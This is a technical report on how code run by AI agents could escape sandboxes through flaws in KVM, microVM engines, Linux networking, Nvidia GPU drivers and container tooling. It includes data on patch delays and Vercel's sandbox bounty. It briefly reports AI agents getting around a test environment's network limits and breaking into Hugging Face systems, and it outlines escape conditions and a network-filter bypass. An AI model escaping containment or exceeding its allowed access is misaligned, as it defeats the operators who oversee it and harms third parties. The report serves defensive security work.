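Nested virtualization lets a guest run its own virtual machines. Developers use it to test operating systems, and a company that rents a virtual machine may use it to start microVMs inside. The processor normally translates a guest's memory addresses into the host's. For guests inside guests, KVM has to use older code that does part of the translation in software, and Januscape and Zapscape are both in that code.

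Researchers published at least two other serious KVM flaws in 2026. Two Amazon engineers found one through automated testing. It dated from Linux 5.13, released in 2021. The engineers reported it on March 4, the developers had final patches two days later, and the fix became public on March 29 (Roy, 2026, *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free*). The flaw could corrupt the host kernel's memory and crash the machine, but nobody demonstrated an escape. Kim disclosed the other, CVE-2026-89775, on September 16. It affects arm64 hosts and was about a year old, according to *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (The Hacker News, 2026). Kim says it allows an escape but has not published a demonstration.

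| Flaw | Processors | Works with nested virtualization off |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw published in March | Intel and AMD | Only if the host also translates memory in software |
| ITScape | arm64 | Yes |
| Januscape | Intel and AMD | No |
| Zapscape | Intel and AMD | No |
| CVE-2026-89775 | arm64 | No |
| CVE-2026-99312 | AMD | No |

An Intel or AMD host that used hardware memory translation and had nested virtualization turned off was therefore safe from all four flaws that affect those processors. Turning off nested virtualization made less difference on arm64, because ITScape works without it. VirtFusion knows of no protection against ITScape other than installing the fix, because guests depend on the component that contains the flaw.

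All four flaws needed the setting, but four are too few to show how many others would. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with as many as half of all such flaws working without it. They are not a random sample, because three of the four are in the code for translating memory in software, where one discovery probably encouraged people to look for more. A flaw in a part of KVM that every guest uses would not need the setting. The setting also does not protect the rest of the host's kernel. PwnEscape, a networking flaw that AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) describes as critical, works whether the setting is on or off.

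Many operators have nested virtualization on without having chosen it. VirtFusion says that current kernels enable it by default for both Intel and AMD, though Red Hat notes that its version 7 left it off. On arm64 it is experimental, and an administrator has to enable it at boot. Terra Security found that many of the cloud providers it surveyed were safe from CVE-2026-99312 because they had not enabled nested virtualization on AMD machines. According to Ubuntu's security notice, customers of a provider that doesn't allow nested virtualization at all were also safe from Januscape.

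OVHcloud considered turning off nested virtualization in response to Januscape but decided against it, because the company could not see which customers used the feature and needed it to move running guests between hosts. It installed the fix and restarted its hosts instead, and Levrard reports that it finished on the eleventh day. The decision is easier for an operator that runs only its own AI agents, since it knows whether their tasks require nested virtualization.

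The other condition, root access in the guest, gives less protection. Customers who rent a virtual machine normally have root, and an operator may grant it to an agent so that the agent can install software. An agent running as an ordinary user would first have to gain root in its guest.

An agent with an account on the host itself could also exploit Januscape if the system lets every user create virtual machines, as The Hacker News reports Red Hat Enterprise Linux does by default. Kim says a local user on such a system could become root without starting from inside a guest. Restricting virtual machine creation to the accounts that need it prevents other accounts from using this method.

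### Xen, Hyper-V and VMware ESXi

KVM's record is unusually easy to study because its entire change history is public. Xen is also open source, and its project publishes a numbered advisory for each issue. Microsoft's Hyper-V and VMware's ESXi are closed source, so outsiders can see when the companies publish a fix but usually can't determine when a flaw entered the code or how long it took to repair. A table like the one for KVM would be mostly empty for these two products, however many flaws they contain.

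In January 2025, Microsoft fixed three Hyper-V flaws, all in one component, that attackers had used before a fix existed. Microsoft said the flaws gave a local attacker full rights on the system, but it did not mention an escape from a guest.

The clearest recent case of attackers using hypervisor escapes involved ESXi, which many companies run in their own datacenters. On March 4, 2025, VMware's owner Broadcom published *VMSA-2025-0004*, an advisory on three flaws with severity scores of 7.1, 8.2 and 9.3. Microsoft had reported the flaws, and Broadcom said it had information that attackers were already using them. The most serious one let someone with administrator rights in a guest run code on the host. CISA added all three to its KEV catalog the same day.

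In *The Great VM Escape* (2026), the security firm Huntress analyzed tools from a break-in and found signs that someone was already developing them in February 2024. If so, attackers could escape ESXi guests, and may have done so, about a year before ESXi's maker released a fix.

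## Small virtual machines for running AI agents' code

Device emulation was the largest source of hypervisor flaws in the 2013 study of Xen and KVM. MicroVMs omit most emulated devices, which makes them attractive for running unreviewed code. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that sells sandboxes, calls the microVM the standard way to run untrusted code from AI agents. A microVM still depends on KVM and the rest of the host's kernel, so it removes only part of the exposed code.

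### Host code that each design exposes

A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something, such as open a file or send data. Linux has more than 400 system calls, and each runs kernel code that may contain flaws. A filter can block some of the calls a container makes to the host's kernel. The default filter in Docker, a widely used tool for running containers, allows 361 system calls unconditionally.

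gVisor and a microVM's own kernel handle most of these calls without the host. For a microVM, the host still runs KVM and an engine, such as Amazon's Firecracker, which is an ordinary program that emulates the guest's disk and network card. If a flaw lets the guest take over the engine, the system calls open to the engine limit what an attacker can do next.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured these differences in five products, each built on a different engine. They ran all five on one physical server with default settings. In the heavier of two tests, each sandbox loaded two Python data libraries 100 times while the researchers recorded which system calls reached the host.

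| Engine | Design | System calls allowed | Different system calls used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 55 | 13 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | Filtered, number unknown | 8 |
| libkrun | MicroVM | No filter | 25 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 84 | 41 |
| runc | Container | No filter | 62 |

Both designs can support the missing filters. The container product runs its containers in a mode that turns off Docker's default filter, and libkrun leaves filtering to the operator.

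Fewer system calls do not always mean less exposed code. A call that sends a network packet can lead into a large part of the kernel, while another may only read the clock.

The researchers also tried to reach 14 kernel features that past exploits had used. gVisor exposed 5 of them, the Firecracker product 7, and the other three products 11 or 12. These scores are hard to compare because the test ran inside the sandbox. Most of the features belong to the guest's kernel in a microVM but to the host's in a container, so a score of 11 is worse for a container. One of the microVM products also had nested virtualization on by default, which most of the 2026 KVM escapes require.

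Sandboxes also differ in how much they reveal about the host. Of 28 details that Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked, the container revealed 10, including the kernel version and the processor's microcode revision, which can indicate what fixes the host lacks. gVisor revealed two, Cloud Hypervisor one, and Firecracker and libkrun none.

Firecracker has a further defense, a helper program called the jailer. antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) explains that the jailer starts with root access, restricts the files and resources that Firecracker can use, gives up its privileges and then starts Firecracker. Code that took over Firecracker would control only an unprivileged process. Flaws in the jailer also matter, because it has root access while it sets up the restrictions. antiTree describes a file-handling flaw in the jailer that affected only Arm processors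 and that Amazon fixed without publicity.

### Recorded flaws and public fuzzing

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 11 CVEs for the five engines in the 24 months to May 20, 2026, compared with thousands for the Linux kernel. They also looked for public fuzzing, the kind of automated testing that syzbot does for the kernel.

| Engine | CVEs | Possible escapes | Leaks of host data | Confined to the sandbox | Public fuzzing |
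|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 18 test programs; developers check that they compile but do not run them routinely |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Continuous, with public results |
| runc | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Two test programs, run by Google's OSS-Fuzz service |

A "possible escape" is a flaw that crosses the boundary to the host, even if nobody has shown a complete takeover. One of the Firecracker flaws is a memory error in its device emulation (CVSS score 8.7). The other is in the jailer and lets an attacker overwrite files on the host (6.0). The Cloud Hypervisor flaw is a memory error in its virtual disk (8.9). Cloud Hypervisor's developers warned that this flaw could lead to a full escape, but nobody had published a complete exploit for either memory error when the study came out.

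The types of flaw reflect the differences between the designs better than the total counts do. All four runc flaws threaten the host, because a container shares the host's kernel. gVisor had no escapes in the period, and its only recorded escape dates from 2018.

The counts in the table are too small to rank the engines. If flaws became public at random, an engine that averaged two every 24 months would have none in about 14% of 24-month periods and four or more in another 14%. All the counts could therefore come from the same underlying rate.

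Libkrun's record of zero CVEs is even weaker evidence, because the project has attracted so little attention. Only about 2,100 users of the code-hosting site GitHub have marked it as a favorite, compared with 34,200 for Firecracker. It has about 72,000 lines of code to Firecracker's 85,000, so it is unlikely to be free of flaws. A short record can also grow quickly. Cloud Hypervisor had one CVE before 2026, then gained two serious ones between February and May, both reported by people outside its core team.

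None of the three microVM engines had continuous public fuzzing. That doesn't rule out private testing, and Amazon engineers found a KVM flaw through automated testing in 2026. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced how the five gVisor and Cloud Hypervisor flaws were discovered and found no sign that a fuzzer had caught any of them. A member of the security team of Qubes OS, an operating system that relies on virtual machines, found the possible Cloud Hypervisor escape in a manual audit. The evidence for gVisor is thinner because Google fixes flaws before announcing them, and its change notes may not include how they were found.

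### Old engine versions inside products

Engine makers usually have a fix ready when they announce a flaw. In the full records of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, 23 of 24 flaws had a fixed version the day they were published, and the remaining fix came 26 days later. Google released its recent gVisor fixes before the flaws were published.

The fixes took much longer to reach some products built on these engines. Developers often write one exact engine version into a product's installation files, which is known as pinning. This stops an untested update from breaking the product, but it also keeps security fixes out until somebody changes the version.

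By May 2026, one microVM product had used the same engine version for 471 days, while the engine's developers released 12 newer versions. The self-hosted edition of another microVM product had kept the same default version for 399 days. The company behind it also runs a hosted edition, but outsiders cannot see which version that uses. The third microVM product moved to a new version every one to three months, and the other two products were up to date.

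These figures give the age of the pinned version, not how long known flaws stayed open. The 471-day-old version lacked two serious fixes, released when it was 381 and 464 days old, so the product had gone without them for 90 and 7 days. On average, about 0.2 known flaws were open over the whole period (97 flaw-days divided by 471 days), but both were open at the end. The 399-day-old version had lacked one serious fix for at least 44 days.

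The container product had every recent runc fix, while two of the three microVM products were missing fixes for their engines, despite their stronger design. The container product's instructions use Docker's own packages, which include a current runc. An operator who installed runc from one Linux distribution instead would have missed three fixes, because the distribution's maintainers considered the changes too intrusive for its older version.

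### Vercel's challenge

On August 18, 2026, Vercel invited anyone eligible to attack its sandbox for two weeks and offered up to $1 million in rewards. Yibelo notes in *PwnEscape* that a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had got around the network limits of a test environment and broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

Vercel's chief technology officer had already used an open-weight model without safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a fuzzer, but it did not escape. According to The Stack, chief executive Guillermo Rauch hoped the challenge would show what frontier models could and could not do against real defenses.

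Each Vercel sandbox is a Firecracker microVM on a physical server that Vercel rents from Amazon, with a container inside the microVM. Vercel assumes that the code in the sandbox is hostile and that it controls the guest's kernel. A separate firewall on the host limits which network addresses the code can contact.

The rules covered attempts to escape to the host or interfere with another customer's sandbox, and attempts to get past the firewall. Escaping the container but not the microVM did not count, because Vercel does not treat the container as a security boundary. Vercel required a working demonstration on a live sandbox for every claim and paid nothing for flaws identified only by reading code.

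Rewards ranged from $1,000 for a low-severity flaw to between $25,000 and $50,000 for a critical one. Vercel reserved the maximum for access to another customer's data. The advertised $1 million was the total pool, enough for 20 reports at the maximum reward. IT Brief New Zealand reported at the launch that Vercel had promised to publish the results whatever the outcome.

Vercel's final tally had one critical finding, according to Yibelo, whose team at the security firm pwn.ai reported it. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) cites another news site's report that Vercel paid $50,000 for the finding. The team also reported a way to bypass the network limits.

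Flaws in those limits matter because code can leak data without escaping its virtual machine. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a separate flaw in Vercel's network filter that could have let an agent send data to destinations the operator had not approved. The security startup AIR made the flaw public on October 12.

### PwnEscape

The critical finding was PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a missing check in the Linux kernel's IPv4 networking code on information that a guest supplies with its network packets. Rauch first announced it as a KVM zero-day, but AlmaLinux points out that it is not in KVM. It is not in Firecracker either. Guests could reach it because the host's kernel processes the traffic from their virtual network cards. The faulty code dates from changes made in 2008 and 2010, so the flaw is about 18 years old, older than Januscape.

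On Vercel's live sandboxes, Yibelo demonstrated only a leak of the host's memory. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the leak yielded about 32 bytes at a time and that a guest could keep repeating it. Vercel confirmed this but said none of the submissions demonstrated access to customers' files, secrets or application data.

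Yibelo produced the more serious effects on pwn.ai's own machines, which the team had set up to match Vercel's. One attack crashed the host, which would stop every sandbox on it, and a separate one ran code on the host as root. Yibelo stressed that the second result was not a claim about any company's live systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 18 | Vercel opens the challenge; Yibelo's team finds the flaw within three days of starting work |
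| September 1 | The challenge closes, and the team has probably reported the flaw by then |
| October 3 | Rauch announces a zero-day without giving technical details |
| By October 15 | Kernel developers add a fix to the main code |
| October 15 | pwn.ai publishes its analysis |
| October 16 | AlmaLinux has fixed kernels ready for testing but not for general use |
| By November 8 | pwn.ai publishes a demonstration against Firecracker |

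The publication date comes from Blanco (2026), in *PwnEscape*. If Vercel received the report while the challenge was open, publication came 44 to 58 days later. According to Yibelo, Vercel identified and warned other affected providers during that time. Rauch's announcement gave attackers 12 days' notice that a serious flaw existed, although it pointed to the wrong part of the kernel.

Michael S. Tsirkin of Red Hat, who wrote the fix, called it "a defence in depth measure" and described a fuller check that he left out, so further changes may follow. The kernel's maintainers gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3. An attacker must already be running code in a guest, as an AI agent in a sandbox does. Nobody had reported a real attack by mid-October.

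AlmaLinux mentioned in October that Yibelo had gained root on a Firecracker host in a lab and was withholding the details. OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported on November 8 that pwn.ai had demonstrated the technique. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes the result as undercutting sandboxes that rely on several layers of defense. The jailer and the filter of 55 system calls restrict the Firecracker process, but not an attacker who controls the host kernel.

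PwnEscape also contradicts a conclusion of the five-product comparison. Andronchik and Lokhmakov wrote in May that a flaw in the host's kernel could lead to an escape from a microVM only if the engine had a flaw too. PwnEscape required no flaw in the engine. It does not appear in Firecracker's CVE record or in a count of KVM flaws, so adding those two would understate what a microVM exposes. An estimate also has to include the networking and storage code that the host runs for the guest.

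### What the challenge could measure

The challenge showed that a skilled team could find at least one serious flaw for a reward of no more than $50,000. The Hacker News reports that the team's main AI model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while people directed the search and checked the results on real systems. Finding the memory leak took three days, not including the work of using it to take control of a host.

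One critical finding isn't enough to estimate how many serious flaws remain, because nobody knows how likely researchers were to find each one. If they had a 50% chance of finding any given flaw during the two weeks, one finding would suggest about two flaws in total, while a 5% chance would suggest about 20. Finding no critical flaws would not have been very reassuring either, since researchers with a 5% chance of finding each of 20 flaws would miss them all about 36% of the time.

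It would help to narrow this down if we knew how many people took part and how many hours they spent on each part of the system, but a tally of accepted reports includes neither. A second contest on the same software would be more informative if it recorded both, because otherwise a fall in findings could just mean that fewer people took part.

The rules also affected the result. Requiring a live demonstration kept out mistaken claims but excluded flaws that researchers had noticed and could not yet exploit. Vercel also excluded classes of flaw it already knew about. A researcher who expected an escape to earn more than $50,000 elsewhere had a reason not to submit it.

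The challenge tested only Vercel's servers, with their particular settings. CVE-2026-99312, the KVM flaw that affects AMD hosts with nested virtualization on, was in Linux throughout the two-week challenge, but KVM's maintainers did not learn of it until October. Vercel's servers may not have met the conditions for the flaw, in which case nobody could have demonstrated it there.

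## Nvidia's GPU drivers

The server that runs an agent's model needs a GPU, and so does any job in which an agent trains or tests other models, but a sandbox that runs an agent's scripts usually doesn't. Programs that use a GPU have to call its driver, which on most AI servers is Nvidia's. Nvidia maintains its Linux driver outside the kernel's source code, so the kernel's CVE counts don't include the driver's flaws.

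### How programs reach the driver

The driver has three main parts. Libraries, including the core of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general calculations on GPUs, turn a program's requests into commands for the card. Modules loaded into the operating system's kernel give each program its share of the card and isolate programs from one another. Firmware on the card handles much of the card's internal management.

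The modules need kernel privileges because the card can read and write the machine's main memory directly. Trusted code has to control which memory each program can let the card access, because without this check a program could read anyone's data.

An operator can block many kernel features without harming an AI workload, but not the GPU driver. A container that uses a GPU needs access to the card's device files, which connect directly to the driver modules in the host's kernel. Even gVisor, which handles most of a container's kernel requests itself, has to forward GPU requests to the host's driver.

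A model that only produces text has little influence on these calls, because the surrounding server software makes them and they are much the same regardless of the text. An agent that can run its own code on a GPU machine has far more control over them.

An operator can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine or use Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software to share it among several. With vGPU, each virtual machine runs its own driver, and a program on the host called the Virtual GPU Manager handles the virtual machines' requests and divides the GPU among them.

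| Arrangement | Where the driver's privileged code runs | What a flaw could give an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Container with a GPU | Host kernel | Control of the host |
| Whole card assigned to one guest | Guest kernel | Control of the guest |
| Card shared through vGPU | Guest kernel, with the manager on the host | Control of the guest or, through the manager, the host |

A guest with a whole card also has direct access to the card's firmware, which the table leaves out.

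### Flaws in the bulletins since 2021

Nvidia announces driver flaws in security bulletins, each of which covers the display driver and usually the vGPU software. Despite its name, the display driver also runs datacenter cards that have no display output. Nvidia's list of bulletins includes CVE numbers only up to early 2025, so later totals have to come from separate reports, which do not cover every bulletin in full.

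| Year | CVEs in display driver bulletins |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 53 |
| 2022 | 58 |
| 2023 | 32 |
| 2024 | 27 |
| 2025 | At least 22 |
| 2026, to December 7 | At least 132 |

Two of the 59 CVEs from 2023 and 2024 had already appeared in a November 2022 bulletin. The first fixes may not have covered every affected version.

Nearly all of the increase in 2026 comes from one bulletin on September 30, in which Nvidia announced 114 CVEs, almost twice as many as in 2023 and 2024 together. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 were in the display driver, including its kernel code and firmware, and rates 63 of these as high severity and 35 as medium. The other 16 were in the vGPU software. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives severity totals for the whole bulletin, and subtracting the driver's flaws leaves one critical, 13 high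 and two medium flaws in vGPU.

As with the Linux kernel, the rise is probably due to more searching, so the low counts for 2023 to 2025 are a poor measure of how many flaws the driver contained then.

Many of the flaws do not matter to a Linux datacenter, but the bulletin list does not separate them by operating system. More detailed records exist for two bulletins. A copy of Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) from October describes six flaws, four in Linux only, one in both Linux and Windows, and one in the Virtual GPU (vGPU) Manager. An advisory from the UAE Cyber Security Council adds two more, one in how Windows libraries are loaded and one in an assistant program for Windows PCs. At least six of these eight therefore affected Linux or vGPU, as did at least 13 of the 15 flaws for May 2026.

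The vGPU flaws matter most for keeping virtual machines separate, because the vGPU manager runs on the host. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, describes one 2025 flaw as a memory error that a malicious guest could trigger, possibly to run its own code. A malicious guest could also exploit the October 2025 flaw. Neither record mentions nested virtualization, which most of the 2026 KVM escapes required.

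The critical flaw from September is in the Virtual GPU Manager for Linux and has a CVSS score of 9.9. Version 3.1 of the scoring system limits flaws that require local access to 9.3, so if Nvidia used that version, it must have rated this one as exploitable over a network. Even so, an attacker on the internet could not necessarily use it, because analysts disagree on how to classify an attack from a guest virtual machine.

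### The 15 flaws of May 2026

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports 14 flaws in the May 19, 2026 bulletin. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists 15, each with its own CVE number, so its count is more reliable.

| Part of the driver | Flaws | Access needed | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Virtual Memory, which gives the processor and GPU a common set of memory addresses | 2 | Ordinary account | Crash |
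| Multi-Instance GPU, which splits a card into hardware partitions | 1 | Ordinary account | Corrupted data or a hang |
| Virtual GPU Manager | 2 | Ordinary account | Running code with more rights |
| Windows driver only | 1 | Ordinary account | Running code with more rights |
| Rest of the driver | 9 | Ordinary account for eight, privileged account for one | Running code with more rights |

Four of the nine flaws in the last row could let a user run code with higher privileges, and all four affect Linux. The most serious, CVE-2026-24187, is a use-after-free in the Linux driver with a score of 8.8. A local flaw can score above 8.4 only if its damage spreads beyond the flawed component, so the score implies that an attacker could harm more than the driver. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists the Virtual GPU Manager and the drivers for Linux hosts and guests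 among the affected products.

Cybersecurity Help rates all 15 flaws as low in severity, while Nvidia rates several as high. The lower rating suits a single-user personal computer better than a shared server, where an agent or another customer may already have the ordinary account that 14 of the flaws require. Cybersecurity Help also describes a "remote attacker" exploiting the two Unified Virtual Memory flaws, but its own CVSS ratings list the required access as local.

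Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026), which covers its personal computers, helps show which flaws affect which operating system. It lists only five of the 15: the Windows-only flaw, three that affect both Windows and Linux, and one in a kernel driver that Cybersecurity Help does not assign to either system. The ten that Dell leaves out are in the Linux driver, the vGPU software or the partitioning of datacenter cards.

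There is no sign that attackers have used CVE-2026-24187. The CVE record in GCVE marks its exploitation as "none". The record marks its technical impact as "total", which means that a successful attacker would control the affected software.

A flaw announced on December 7, CVE-2026-65152, also has a score of 8.8. Schock (2026) reports in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* that the Linux driver checks permissions incorrectly. A user without administrator rights who can open the GPU's device files can write to memory shared with the host that should be read-only. Ordinary GPU jobs need the same device files, so an operator cannot block access to them without also blocking use of the GPU.

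### Bulletins, branches and CUDA

From March 2023 to January 2025, Nvidia published a display driver bulletin about every 95 days on average. The gaps ranged from 33 to 127 days, so administrators cannot plan updates around a fixed date as they can with Microsoft's monthly patches.

Nvidia can release fixed drivers well before the bulletin that discloses the flaws. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates the Windows driver with the May 2026 fixes to April 28, three weeks before the bulletin. The CVE records followed a week after the bulletin, according to Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026), so a Windows administrator whose scanner relied on them would have learned of the flaws 28 days after the fix was available. Some Linux drivers have also come out early. LinuxSecurity's *NVIDIA Release Details of Security Issues and Release New Drivers* describes what appears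 to be the March 2023 bulletin, for which two of the four fixed Linux versions came out the same day and the other two were already available. An early release mainly helps operators who always install the newest driver, because others do not yet know that it fixes security flaws.

Nvidia maintains several branches of the driver at once and adds security fixes to each. The first number of a version identifies its branch:

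| Bulletin | Fixed Linux versions |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | 470.182.03, 515.105.01, 525.105.17, 530.41.03 |
| October 2025 | 535.274.02, 570.195.03, 580.95.05 |
| May 2026 | 535.309.01, 580.159.03, 595.71.05 |
| December 2026 | 580.196.11, 595.112.13, 620.73.04 |

The October 2025 versions come from heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*. An operator on branch 580 could have installed the fixes from the last three bulletins in the table without changing branches. Branch 535 is missing from the December row, either because it does not contain the flaw or because Nvidia no longer supports it. Support for old hardware can last longer than support for a driver branch. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia plans security updates through 2028 for three old generations of cards, including Volta,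 which many datacenters bought for AI from 2017 on.

Operators have a reason to stay on one driver branch because a new driver can change an AI framework's speed or expose a bug, even though newer drivers normally run programs built for older CUDA releases. Each CUDA release also requires a minimum driver version. Many operators therefore test one combination of driver, CUDA release and framework and then keep it. Security fixes within a branch are meant to be less disruptive than moving to a new one, though operators may still want to repeat their tests.

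Installing even a small update interrupts work. The kernel modules and the libraries have to come from the same driver version, so an administrator must replace them together and stop every program that uses the GPU. Such an interruption is expensive during a training run that occupies hundreds of servers for weeks.

Wrong version numbers add to the delay. TechRadar told Linux users in May to install version 590.48.01 or newer, but that version predates the fixes and is not in any of the three branches that received them. AhnLab describes version 580.159.03 as affected, while Vulners lists only earlier versions in that branch as affected. A scanner that used AhnLab's range would keep flagging a machine as vulnerable after its administrator had installed the fix.

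Nvidia's bulletins list the driver versions that contain a fix but not how many machines run them, so they cannot show how old the drivers in use are. Operators may delay a patch because they doubt they need it. In a question on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, the operator of GPU servers on a financial company's closed network asked whether patching was mandatory, given that the flaw requires local access and the network has no outside connection. A closed network keeps out remote attackers, but an AI agent running on one of those servers would already have local access.

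An operator who updates the driver once a year leaves each flaw open for about six months after its bulletin, on average, if bulletins are spread evenly. By Little's law, an average of about 15 CVEs would then be open at any time at the 2023 and 2024 rate of about 30 a year. At the 2026 rate, the average would be at least 66. These figures include Windows-only flaws, so a Linux server would have fewer.

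### What outsiders can inspect and test

Nvidia published the source code of its Linux kernel modules in 2022. The driver's libraries and firmware remain closed, and their compiled files take up several times as much space as the modules. File size doesn't reliably show the amount of code, because the files also contain data and versions of the same code for different cards. Without a line count for the closed parts, nobody outside Nvidia can calculate a bug density for the whole driver.

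Researchers can read the source of the kernel modules, which contain the code that matters most for control of the host. They have to study the rest of the driver in compiled form, which is slower. Nvidia publishes each release of the modules as one large update rather than as individual changes, so outsiders can compare releases but cannot measure how long flaws stayed hidden as precisely as Qu could from the Linux kernel's detailed history.

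Automated testing has found flaws in GPU drivers for years. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) is a retrospective on GraphicsFuzz, a tool that tests how drivers handle shaders, the small programs that calculate an image. GraphicsFuzz rewrites a shader in ways that should leave the image unchanged. If the image changes or the machine crashes, the driver probably has a bug.

GraphicsFuzz found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that the researchers tested, including products from all the major GPU designers. Some were security flaws, including one that let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on one Samsung phone. Apple fixed a memory error in its phone software, and Nvidia fixed a flaw that could freeze a Linux machine. Google bought the company behind GraphicsFuzz in 2018 and used the method to add hundreds of tests to the suite that drivers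 for the Vulkan graphics standard must pass.

GraphicsFuzz's automated search found bugs in drivers from every major GPU designer. The results are less informative about AI servers, because GraphicsFuzz worked through graphics interfaces and mainly tested the part of the driver that translates shaders. AI workloads mostly use CUDA, which takes a different path through the libraries before reaching the same kernel modules.

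Two newer tools with almost the same name do test CUDA, but they look for errors in the programs that use the driver. *CuFuzz* (2026) translates GPU programs into CPU code so that existing tools can detect memory errors. It found several previously unknown errors in 14 benchmark programs. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, instead run the whole program on a real GPU and track which instructions each test reaches. They argue that testing GPU functions in isolation produces false alarms, because the tests may use inputs that the rest of the program would never pass to those functions. Both tools can make AI software more reliable, but fixing errors in these programs does not stop a user from deliberately attacking the driver.

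University researchers have found flaws in Nvidia's driver. Nvidia credits two researchers at Seoul National University with finding one of the serious flaws from May 2026, a missing permission check in the kernel code for Windows and Linux. It also credits a group at Yonsei University with finding a driver flaw from 2024 and one at VU Amsterdam with finding the vGPU flaw from October 2025. Nvidia confirmed all three, but it does not say in its acknowledgments how the researchers found them or how many other reports it rejected. Nvidia credits outsiders with finding seven of the 15 flaws from May 2026, including the worst. Its own staff may have found the other eight.

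### AMD's driver

AMD's main Linux driver is part of the kernel's source code, so the kernel team assigns CVE numbers to its flaws under the same broad policy it applies to the rest of the kernel. Nvidia decides which of its own flaws get CVE numbers, so a higher CVE count for AMD would not show that its driver was less secure.

AMD's kernel code is easier to study because its history is public. Qu's figure of 1.4 years for the mean lifetime of GPU driver bugs covers the drivers in the kernel's source, which include AMD's but not Nvidia's. However, AMD's firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot inspect its whole system either.

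Fixes also reach AMD machines differently. Operators who use the driver built into the kernel get them with the distribution's kernel updates, after the same delays as other kernel fixes. Those who choose AMD's separate datacenter driver package have to match its version to their AI software, much as Nvidia's customers do with CUDA.

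## Container and cluster software

Before a GPU job can call the driver, other programs must build its container and connect it to the card. Several of these programs run as root on the host while handling files from the container. A bug in one of these programs can let a container take over the host even if the kernel and driver work correctly.

### What happens when a GPU job starts

Most organizations that use containers manage them with Kubernetes. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the project, found that 82% of container users ran it in production. On a Kubernetes cluster, a GPU job starts like this:

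1. The Kubernetes API server receives the request and checks the account's permissions.
2. A scheduler chooses a machine with a free GPU, and the kubelet, a Kubernetes program on that machine, orders the container.
3. A program called containerd downloads the container's image, which is a package of files and settings, and sets up the network.
4. The container runtime, runc, separates the container's processes from the rest of the machine and limits their resources.
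5. Nvidia's Container Toolkit places the GPU's device files and driver libraries inside the container.
6. The runtime applies the remaining restrictions and starts the job's program.

On a single machine without Kubernetes, a user typically starts a container through Docker, which passes the request to containerd. Operators of Kubernetes clusters often install the Nvidia Container Toolkit through another Nvidia product, the GPU Operator.

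| Program | Where it runs | Usual rights |
|---|---|---|
| API server | The cluster's control machines | Authority over every machine in the cluster |
| Kubelet, containerd, Docker | Each machine, all the time | Root |
| runc | Each machine, mainly while a container starts | Root |
| Container Toolkit | Each machine, while a GPU container starts | Root |
| The job's own program | Inside the container | Whatever the container allows |

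The Toolkit works before the container's restrictions are all in force. Wiz, a cloud security firm owned by Google, points out that the Toolkit operates from the host on a file system whose contents the image's author controls. A mistake in handling those files can therefore affect the host's files.

Some accounts have root access without having to exploit a flaw. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* quotes Docker's security team as saying that anyone who can use Docker's API effectively has root on the host. An operator who gives an agent access to the API so that it can build containers therefore also effectively gives it root on the host.

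### The Container Toolkit since 2024

Nvidia has had to fix at least seven CVEs in the Toolkit since September 2024. These four are the most serious ones with published details:

| Flaw | Kind | CVSS score | Published | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race condition | 9.0 | September 26, 2024 | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Race condition left by the first fix | 8.3 | February 2025 | 1.17.4 |
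| CVE-2025-23266 | Untrusted search path | 9.0 | July 15, 2025 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Race condition | 8.5 | July 1, 2026 | 1.19.1 |

In this type of race condition, a program checks something, such as a file, then uses it a moment later, after it may have changed. A program with an untrusted search path looks for files it needs in a place an attacker can influence.

Wiz reported CVE-2024-0132 to Nvidia on September 1, 2024, and Nvidia released a fixed version 25 days later. An attacker who controlled a container image could gain full access to any vulnerable host that ran it. According to Wiz's *CVE-2024-0132* (2024), Amazon's updated system images for GPU machines in Kubernetes clusters are dated September 28, two days after Nvidia's release.

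Wiz confirmed that the flaw also affected gVisor when it ran GPU containers. It does not appear in gVisor's CVE record because the error was in the Toolkit. A sandbox engine's CVE record therefore understates the exposure of a sandbox with a GPU.

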